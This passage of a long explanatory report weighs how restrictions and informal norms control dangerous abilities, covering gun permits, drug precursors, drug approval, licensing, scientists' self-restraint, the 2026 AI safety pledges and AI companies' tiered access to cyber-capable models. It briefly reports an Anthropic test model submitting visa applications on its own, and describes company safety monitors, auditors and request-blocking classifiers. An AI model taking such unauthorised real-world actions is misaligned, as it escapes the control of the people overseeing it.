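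Guns resemble pesticides in this respect. Nearly 90% of people who try to kill themselves with a gun die, far more than with most other methods, so delaying access to a gun can save someone even if they attempt suicide another way. McCourt and colleagues estimated that Connecticut's licence requirement reduced gun suicides by 23% to 41%, and that Missouri's repeal of its own increased them by 24%. An earlier study of both states found changes of about 15%, but its second method did not confirm the increase in Missouri. RAND's reviewers found moderate evidence that waiting periods, which delay purchases by days but refuse nobody permanently, reduce both gun suicides and homicides.

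### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Makers of illegal methamphetamine need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold and asthma medicines. In the early 1990s dealers could buy ephedrine tablets in bulk with little paperwork. Congress then made distributors register and keep records, and let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) refuse or withdraw registration. In mid-1995 the DEA shut down two large suppliers, which may have provided more than half the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine.

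Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used records from hospitals, treatment centres and the police in California to study the effects of an attempt to cut off the supply of methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, treatment admissions by 35%, and use among people who had been arrested by 55%. Few attempts to cut off a drug have had such large measured effects. But property crime and violent crime, which people often blame on methamphetamine, did not fall substantially.

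The shortage soon ended as producers found other ingredients and suppliers. Prices were back to normal within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were nearly back to their earlier levels within 18 months. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* compares this with a heroin shortage in Australia, where isolation let police restrict the supply much more than American authorities ever have. The temporary benefits in California still mattered, since people who stayed out of hospital in 1995 were better off even if others were admitted in 1997. But the DEA would have had to find another pair of dominant suppliers every year or two to sustain those benefits.

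The study's main limitation is that it covers one sudden event. Other things could have changed in the same few months, although they are unlikely to have raised the price, lowered the purity and reduced hospital admissions all at once. The study also measures the effect of closing two exceptionally large suppliers, which provides little evidence about the effect of registering hundreds of small ones.

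In 2004, states began to restrict retail sales too. Pharmacies had to keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check buyers' identification and limit how much each person bought. A federal law extended such rules nationwide in 2006. Because the states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare those that already had the rules with those that did not. It found that the number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%, but found no evidence that consumption changed. Imports, especially from Mexico, could replace what the small laboratories had made.

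Having fewer laboratories is still a benefit, because they catch fire, poison the children who live in them and leave toxic waste. But the pharmacy rules also harmed people with colds. To keep a decongestant on open shelves, manufacturers switched many products to phenylephrine, and in 2023 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded unanimously that phenylephrine doesn't work when swallowed. Americans had spent about $1.8 billion the year before on products containing it, though some of those products also contained ingredients that do work. The rules resemble Mill's register with a limit on quantity added, and they show that even a mild control can push many harmless buyers towards an ineffective product.

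### Making drug companies prove that medicines work

The clearest American example of shifting the burden of proof is drug regulation. Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could normally start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. A 1962 law required them to prove that the drug was also effective and to wait for FDA approval, so a new drug now stayed off the market if the agency did nothing.

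In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the new law had cost patients. Companies had introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the size of the market in earlier years to predict how many they would have introduced without the law. The prediction was close to the old rate, so he attributed nearly the whole decline to the law. He then checked whether the law had saved patients money by keeping useless drugs off the market. If it had, doctors should have been keener on the new drugs that remained, but the sales figures showed little sign of this. He concluded that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all their prescription drug spending.

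Both halves of the calculation are open to doubt. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules changed much less. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. So something besides American law made discovery harder in both countries, and Peltzman blamed the law for too much. But the law seems to have roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug.

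Peltzman's estimate of the savings depends on doctors being able to tell which drugs work, and many could not. The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, and expert panels reviewed those approved since 1938. By 1984 the FDA had ruled 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about three in ten, though doctors had prescribed many of them for years. A patient who takes a useless drug wastes money and, if it replaces a treatment that works, also misses the benefit of that treatment. Peltzman's figures could hardly capture this second harm, so the true loss from the law was probably smaller than he thought, and there may have been none.

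Supporters of the 1962 law often cite thalidomide, which harmed more than 10,000 children before birth, very few of them American. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the US market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. But she did this under the 1938 law, which didn't require companies to prove that drugs worked. The case supports checking safety in advance. It also shows how much the 60-day rule depended on one stubborn official, because the drug could have gone on sale if she had let the deadline pass.

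Later research separates the harm caused by delay from the harm caused by requiring proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than 56,000 years, even if faster review was to blame for every drug approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Companies still had to prove the same things, so the gain came from better staffing.

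Deadlines may also have caused harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings later or to leave the market. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, staff were rushing difficult cases. The sensible remedy would then be to hire more reviewers or let them extend the hardest reviews, since abolishing the deadlines would bring back the old delays.

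### Licences to work

Pharmacists, electricians and, in many American states, barbers must prove their competence before they can practise. Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, surveyed American workers and found that 29% needed a government licence. Licensed workers earned about 18% more than otherwise similar people without one. Some of that gap may reflect skill the survey didn't measure, but workers with optional government certificates had a much smaller pay advantage. This suggests that much of the extra pay comes from keeping competitors out.

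Stricter licensing rules often raise prices for customers, and researchers have often failed to find that they improve service. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) examined the dental records of new Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with stricter or looser rules for dentists. Prices were higher in the stricter states, but recruits from those states did not have healthier teeth. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) studied states that let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision. Tighter limits raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) found that people hiring someone for home repairs through a website were influenced by prices and reviews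 but hardly by licences, and were no more satisfied in states with stricter rules.

Infant deaths and customer ratings are crude measures of quality, since a bad electrician's work may not cause a fire for ten years. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) tried to avoid this problem by inferring quality from what customers will pay. They looked at occupations that some states license and others don't. Customers valued licensed work more highly, enough to offset about 80% of the higher prices, so licences seem to raise quality somewhat, or at least customers' confidence. But after counting the time workers spend on training, Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing reduces the total value that workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12%. The estimates don't apply to occupations that every state licenses, such as surgery.

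Licensing looks better where incompetence kills people and customers can't recognise it. In the early 20th century, when childbirth was far more dangerous than it is now, many American states began to require training and examinations for midwives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared states that adopted these rules at different times and estimated that the rules reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. A midwife who didn't wash her hands could infect a mother who had no way of judging her methods.

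### When restriction worked

| What was restricted | Who had to prove what | Measured benefit | Measured cost | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns, Connecticut and Missouri | Buyers, that they met the conditions for a permit | Gun homicides 28–40% lower with a permit law, and 17–47% higher after repeal | The main studies measured only deaths | At least ten years in Connecticut |
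| The most toxic pesticides, Sri Lanka | Nobody, once the Registrar had banned a product | Suicides 44% lower in 2005 than in 1995 | No detectable loss of crops | Decades, with further bans |
| Bulk methamphetamine ingredients, US, 1995 | Distributors, that they were fit to register | Related hospital admissions 50% lower | Not measured | Price effect four months, health effects about 18 months |
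| Cold medicines, US, from 2004 | Buyers, who they were | 36% fewer laboratories, no change in drug use | Many buyers got a decongestant that doesn't work | Still in force |
| New medicines, US, from 1962 | Makers, that the drug worked as well as being safe | About three in ten older products found ineffective | Fewer new drugs, and roughly double the cost of developing one | Still in force |
| Work in licensed trades, US | Workers, that they were competent | Fewer deaths in childbirth, little detectable in many other trades | Higher prices, and a 12% loss of value where states disagree | Usually permanent |

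The pesticide bans and the action against methamphetamine both removed a chemical that people were using to do harm, but the bans worked for decades and the action against methamphetamine for about a year, mainly because the users differed. A suicidal crisis often passes, and a person who survives it usually doesn't go looking for a banned insecticide. Someone dependent on a drug keeps wanting it and will pay for it, so new suppliers can profit by getting round the restriction. Buyers also had good substitutes for Californian methamphetamine, while the pesticides that remained legal in Sri Lanka still killed insects well but were less likely to kill people. In the break-even rule, *d*, the share of people who get the means elsewhere, was low for the pesticides and rose quickly towards 1 for the drug.

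Handgun permits fall somewhere between these cases. A determined criminal in America can usually find an illegal gun, but many killings start with a quarrel, and some of the people who would need a permit don't bother to get a gun illegally. Permits seem to have reduced homicides even though officials could not have predicted which applicants would kill, as with any screen for rare violence. Part of the reduction may come from people who never applied, or from sellers who could no longer claim ignorance when they sold a gun to a criminal. The studies can't separate these effects from the effect of refusing permits.

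In medicine and the trades, the main concern is whether makers and workers are competent, rather than whether they are malicious. Requiring proof in advance helped most there when customers couldn't judge quality and mistakes were deadly, and least when customers could easily see the result and complain.

None of these studies measures the effect of restriction on rare catastrophes. They can detect effects because the harms they study are common. Missouri, for example, has several hundred gun homicides a year, enough to make a 20% change noticeable. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that even mass shootings are too rare, and 50 states too few, for most effects to be measurable. Suppose a certain kind of attack happens once in 20 years on average, and a restriction halves the rate. The chance of 20 years without an attack is then 61% with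 the restriction and 37% without it. If we first thought the restriction was equally likely to have worked or done nothing, 20 years without an attack should raise the probability that it worked from 50% to only about 62%. Scientists' moratoria on risky research are hard to judge for the same reason. An engineered pandemic would also cross borders, so there would be no unaffected country to compare with.

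The results also don't transfer easily from common harms to rare ones. Restrictions worked best against impulsive people, but someone who spends a year making a pathogen is not acting on impulse, and may wait or look elsewhere. On the other hand, the methamphetamine market recovered because thousands of customers were still willing to pay for the drug. A lone attacker who needs one unusual ingredient doesn't create that kind of demand, so cutting off his supplier might work for much longer than it did in California.

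## Can informal norms do the work of rules?

Most of the restrictions in those studies needed an official who could refuse, inspect or punish. The forum post on increased ability to kill put more hope in social norms, shared expectations that people enforce through reputation, approval and exclusion instead of law. Norms need no licensing office and can reach laboratories that no inspector visits. Some people obey out of conscience, even when nobody could find out. Others obey because they expect gossip, retaliation or losing collaborators.

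### Neighbours who ignore the law

Cattle in Shasta County, California, often wander onto other people's land. In some parts of the county, ranchers are legally liable for the damage, while in others they usually aren't if the land is unfenced. In *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson reports that this difference hardly mattered. Nearly everyone thought that a rancher should keep his animals off a neighbour's grass, whatever the law was. The judges, lawyers and insurance adjusters he interviewed knew less about some of the rules than the landowners did.

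Landowners put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom, including for things like water supply and fence repairs. One man who lost six or seven tons of hay to a neighbour's cattle turned down replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt. People who let their account get too far out of balance faced gossip and measured retaliation, then a complaint to the county, then a demand for money, and only then a lawsuit. Gossip was usually enough, since many families planned to stay for good. It had little effect on the owner of the cattle that ate the hay, who seemed not to care what his neighbours thought. Ranchers who let their herds roam the mountains in summer were also less careful, perhaps because they dealt only briefly with the people whose land the animals reached.

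The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke it and kept half of each fine. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions and that users could help change, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Outside governments also let the users organise themselves, and large systems were run at several levels.

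Both studies describe people who deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others are doing, and encounter few outsiders. The harms are also small enough to survive. A cow in a hayfield does limited damage, so the victim can telephone the owner and wait to see whether it happens again. Penalties that rise with each offence work only if a community can withstand the first one, and it may not withstand the publication of a recipe for a pathogen.

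Neither case is purely informal. Törbel had written rules and fines, and Shasta County had courts as a last resort. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's later book, notes that he sometimes acknowledges that law also affects informal order. Another review, *The Irrelevance of Law* in Reason, says Ellickson doesn't explore where the norms came from, and suggests that societies with better norms may have gradually replaced those with worse ones. If so, norms develop by trial and error, but a norm about a new weapon would have to exist before anything went wrong.

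### Physicists who stopped publishing

Norms are in some ways well suited to controlling scientists, because scientists know one another, depend on reputation, and publish much of what they do. In early 1939, soon after physicists learned that uranium nuclei could split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that a bomb might be possible if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to cause more splits. He asked colleagues to keep such results out of the journals. Enrico Fermi, who worked with him in New York, thought a bomb was a remote possibility but reluctantly agreed.

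Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not withhold its results. Szilard had written to him in February, but in March the group published evidence in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and in April it estimated more than three for each split. Szilard and Fermi then published their own results, since withholding them no longer protected anything. Also in April, two groups of German physicists alerted their government to the possible uses of fission. One group had been enough to defeat the agreement, and it didn't need bad motives to do so. Waiting could lose it credit for a major discovery, and it had little reason to believe that everyone else would wait too.

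A second attempt went better. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium, and British colleagues protested. The American physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay publication. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors could keep their claim to priority. The arrangement mostly held until government secrecy replaced it. It relied on a few editors rather than on every physicist's restraint, and the war had given people a strong reason to cooperate.

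Fermi had also withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many. In Germany, Walther Bothe's measurement on less pure graphite suggested that graphite wouldn't work, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much difference this made. The silence also drew attention to the work, which its organisers hadn't expected. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

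In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat kept quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction, but he changed his mind when war broke out because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg write in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that he triggered the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. That probably gives him too much credit, because Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made a separate case to the government in March 1940. But his case fits the general pattern, in which several people knew the same secret and any of them could reveal it.

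### From Asilomar to mirror life

Biologists have tried restraint more often. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading American scientists called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers observed the pause until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments judged riskier. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into conditions for its grants, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding.

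Asilomar is the standard example of successful self-restraint, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and the pause lasted only months. The experiments also proved less dangerous than many had feared, so the episode doesn't show that the precautions prevented a disaster. The participants mostly discussed accidents and left biological weapons aside. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and scientists' disapproval could not have stopped it.

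Software researchers routinely follow a norm called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw tells the maker privately, gives it a fixed time to prepare a repair, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. The deadline matters because a maker that could keep the flaw secret indefinitely would have less reason to fix it. Finders get credit and sometimes money, and they deal with the same companies again, so both sides gain from following the norm. The norm works less well when many parties have to prepare. Researchers told chip makers about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in June 2017, and the companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but they had to do so six days early because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to Linux and begun to guess the reason. Criminals and brokers who sell flaws don't follow the norm, but honest researchers often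 find the same flaws, and a repair can then make the criminals' knowledge useless. People can't be protected against a pathogen as quickly as software can be repaired.

An informal norm failed in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. An international summit in 2015 had concluded that such births would be irresponsible without better evidence of safety and broad social agreement. He knew this but seems to have expected praise. Several scientists abroad knew at least some of his plans, and some tried to dissuade him, but none raised a public alarm in time. His university dismissed him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Disapproval may have discouraged imitators, but it came after the girls were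 born. A norm against doing something is therefore weaker without a second norm about whom to warn when someone plans to do it.

The campaign against mirror life is an attempt to act earlier. Many of life's molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and organisms use only one of them. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants. They said nobody should build one or fund attempts to do so unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Their proposal is a restricted default that doesn't rely on a law. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

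By the end of 2025 nobody had built a mirror cell, and most researchers thought one was at least a decade away. Participants at meetings in Paris and Manchester that year widely agreed that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but agreed much less about which earlier steps to forbid. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, defended that work, partly because the body breaks such molecules down slowly, which could make them good drugs. The campaign had produced no treaty, so it depended on researchers and funders. It has better prospects than Szilard's first attempt because there is still time to talk and nobody expects mirror bacteria to help win a war. But more laboratories will probably become able to make them, and the norm will have to last much longer than the pause before Asilomar.

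### When ten careful people decide separately

Szilard's trouble with Paris is an example of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All ten mean well, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a chance of about 40% that at least one publishes. The arithmetic is the same as for rare malice among many holders, but a perfect test of character would not help here, because the laboratory that publishes has made an error of judgment. The most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the prize most.

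In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of the value of acting is the true value plus a random error, which can make something harmful look beneficial. If the true harm equals one standard deviation of the error, each person has about a 16% chance of being fooled, and four people are enough to make release about as likely as not. If the harm is three times as large, each person's chance falls to about 0.13%, and ten people would release it about 1.3% of the time. The curse is strongest where the balance of good and harm is close or hard to judge. The model assumes people make independent mistakes. Ten physicists who have read the same papers may all be right or wrong together, which would bring the risk in the first example down towards 16%, the risk with one person.

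Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the bias. They can share evidence and reasoning before acting, though this can be impossible if the evidence is itself the dangerous secret. Each person can also set a higher bar by asking what they would think if they knew that everyone else had decided against acting. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but each of two actors should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four should require at least 1.

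A third way is to leave the decision to the group while keeping one's own opinion. If the ten laboratories took a majority vote, six of them would have to make the same mistake for the vote to go wrong. The chance of that is about three in a million if the mistakes are independent. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would reduce the risk from 40% to 5%. When a vote is impractical, people could follow existing laws and customs, or imagine how a vote would go. In the early 2000s, some people thought two studies could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen risky papers and take outside advice, and Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped.

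It is less clear who should vote. Limiting the vote to people able to act leaves out everyone who gave up the work because they thought it was too dangerous, so the remaining voters may be too optimistic. It also leaves out the people a mistake would kill. But if a laboratory that plans to go ahead whatever the result gets a vote, it can influence the others without giving anything up.

The main objection to the principle is that it silences dissenters who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Many scientific and moral advances also began with people their contemporaries wanted to stop. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones, and that outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg's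 leak. They also suggest that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, and that the curse usefully offset this. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they may need more restraint.

These replies only partly answer the objection. In many disputes, a dissenter can follow the principle by arguing in public instead of acting alone, as Bostrom and colleagues intend. Someone who thinks scientists should build mirror bacteria can say so without building any. But Ellsberg couldn't make his case without revealing the papers. A norm of conformity is therefore safer if dissenters can take secret evidence to someone independent who has the power to act on it. The norm is also easier to defend for weapon recipes, where a mistake could kill millions, than for evidence that officials are lying.

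The curse works in reverse when any one person can stop a project. If each of ten reviewers has a veto and independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous, they will block about 40% of safe projects. Adding reviewers with vetoes to a licensing scheme therefore makes it more likely to block safe projects.

### Would people with lethal power refrain from using it?

The forum post expresses the hope that everyone with great destructive power will take care never to strike first. The usual model for this hope is the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which programs met repeatedly and chose each time whether to cooperate. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied the other program's previous move. In each round, two players who both cooperated got 3 points each, and two who betrayed each other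 got 1 each. A player who betrayed a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got nothing. With these scores, the threat of being copied makes betrayal unprofitable only if the chance of another round is at least two in three.

Reciprocity can restrain a government or a gang that others can find and that has something to lose. But someone who plans to die in an attack doesn't expect to face retaliation, and neither does someone who plans to kill everyone able to retaliate. An anonymous attacker may expect to deal with the victims many more times, but they don't know whom to punish. After the 2001 anthrax attacks, investigators spent years suspecting the wrong man.

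The post also proposed learning from societies where anyone can kill anyone. The !Kung of the Kalahari were such a society, because the men hunted with poisoned arrows. They shared food, mocked boasters and worked hard to calm quarrels, but the anthropologist Richard Lee still found 22 killings between 1920 and 1955. That is about 29 per 100,000 people a year, several times the present rate in the United States, though the rate is uncertain because the population was small. People there valued a headman's court that opened in 1948, partly because an outsider could settle disputes before they became deadly. These norms may have prevented many killings, but a similar rate would be unbearable if each killer could destroy a city.

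Conscience can restrain people when the threat of retaliation doesn't. Most people would not commit mass murder even if they were sure to escape punishment. Norms can also lead friends and colleagues to report someone who is planning an attack. But Schneier's worry about the most extreme person still applies, because if one person can use a weapon alone, a norm against using it works only if nearly everybody follows it.

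### Are norms freer than laws?

Norms appeal to people who worry about the officials who grant licences. Nobody goes to prison for breaking a norm, people can make exceptions without amending a statute, and someone who dislikes one group's norms can often join another group. But Mill warned in *On Liberty* that society can practise a tyranny worse than many kinds of political oppression, because it "leaves fewer means of escape" and reaches further into the details of life. He therefore wanted protection against prevailing opinion as well as against magistrates.

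Mill's warning applies well to scientists. Suppose a rumour gives a biologist a reputation for reckless work. Journal editors take longer to reply, collaborators find other partners, and grant reviewers mark down the next proposal. Each of these people should be free to act this way, but the biologist has no charge to answer and nobody to appeal to. A licensing office that behaved like this would probably lose in court. Norms can also enforce prejudices that have nothing to do with danger, or discourage people from questioning whether the danger is real.

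But Mill accepted that we may avoid someone we think badly of, and may warn others if we think the person's example or company could harm them. He objected to society using disapproval to control conduct that concerned only the person who chose it. Publishing a weapon recipe plainly concerns other people, so he could accept strong disapproval of it. His argument is therefore more a reason to apply norms against dangerous research fairly than an objection to them. A journal that refuses risky papers can publish its criteria, give reasons and let authors appeal, much as a good licensing office would. The communities Ostrom studied also had easy ways to settle disputes, which a crowd of angry strangers online usually lacks.

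### The AI pledges of 2026

AI companies have now made several promises that depend on this kind of enforcement. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page White House accord with President Trump, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of directors that receives the reports. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

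The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described the accord as in many ways a positive step that left other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies can reduce the risks.

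The companies are few and meet often, as an informal norm requires, but outsiders see little of what they do. Duball also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives pressed for faster testing of a model, which then went ahead without proper security checks even though staff had raised concerns. An internal safety team can't help much if managers can ignore it. Companies outside the agreement matter too, and the six members do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

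In October the government's new AI task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. This resembles the second step in Shasta County, a complaint to the authorities, except that the authorities here had not said what they would do next. The accord does state that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Companies that believe this have a reason to keep their promises now.

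The accord originally had no dates. The White House published the deadlines below on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Deadline | What each company promised | What outsiders would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor | Who it is, what it may inspect and who may read its findings |
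| 31 December 2026 | A roadmap for technical controls | Dates and measurable goals |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards themselves |
| 31 January 2027 | To aim for a meeting of an independent board committee | Whether it met, and what the company did afterwards |

The developers' safety pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

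A day later, on 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation published ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland. They require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to stay under human control, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). It is unclear whether AI companies signed them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, while the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that people from such companies contributed and that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles may still influence a formal agreement on AI, which Britain hopes to conclude at the G20 summit in November 2027. By themselves, they are too general for anyone to prove that a company has broken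 them.

Earlier voluntary commitments give some idea of how well informal norms might work. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records that 15 companies made such commitments to President Biden in 2023 and that Apple joined them in 2024. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was just over half the available marks, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some may have had good security that they didn't describe. But if outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping a promise, the company has little to lose by breaking it.

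Anthropic's change of policy shows how competition can weaken a more demanding promise. In 2023 the company committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if others did not, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument has some force, and Joliot-Curie's group could have said much the same about publishing. But a promise is weak if a company may drop it when keeping it becomes a burden. Ostrom's villagers solved a similar problem by following the rules as long as most others did, and monitors told them whether others were complying. The equivalent for AI would be a promise to pause if named rivals also paused, with an inspection that each of them could trust.

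Meeting the deadlines would be weak evidence that the 2026 pledges bind, because hiring an auditor is cheap and a company might have done it anyway. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company is equally likely to take the accord seriously or to want only good publicity, and would meet the deadlines with 95% probability in the first case and 80% in the second. Meeting them would raise the probability that it was serious from 50% to only about 54%. Delaying a profitable model because of an auditor's objection would be much better evidence. If a serious company would do that half the time and an insincere one only 5% of the time, a single delay would raise the probability from 50% to about 91%. The accord could produce such evidence if auditors published their objections and what the companies did about them. It would also help if the other signatories refused to work with a company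 that broke its pledges, as ranchers might with a bad neighbour.

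## How do AI companies decide who may use restricted abilities?

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to monitor themselves, and some also screen their customers. A model that can find a security flaw in a hospital's software is useful to both the hospital and attackers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI set up application forms, identity checks and tiers of access to try to tell legitimate users from attackers.

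### From structured access to verified access

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed *structured access*, in which a developer keeps a model on its own computers and lets people use it only through a controlled interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explains that the developer can then enforce rules, watch for misuse and cut people off. The developer can't do any of this with copies of a model whose weights it has published.

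Structured access doesn't require developers to know who their users are. A developer could let almost anyone sign up and rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. This works when requests reveal the user's purpose, but in computer security they often don't. An engineer checking whether a flaw is real may ask for an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), and a thief may ask for the same thing in the same words. The developer has to refuse both, help both, or find out who is asking. Under *verified access*, the developer gives stronger abilities only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

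### Anthropic's partners and tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing rather than releasing the model to the public. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the aim as giving defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models reached the public or criminals.

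In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. So Anthropic chose them largely for how much the world would lose if they didn't have access. It also said that a general release would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built.

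Anthropic's public models now refuse most cybersecurity work. The company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the abilities that let a security team find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Ordinary customers can still review their own code, repair known flaws and sort through security alerts. But classifiers, programs that scan requests and block some, may stop these customers from analysing malicious software or checking whether a flaw is exploitable.

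The Cyber Verification Program lifts some of these blocks for approved users. Anthropic started it in April and merged it with Project Glasswing on 6 October, creating three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
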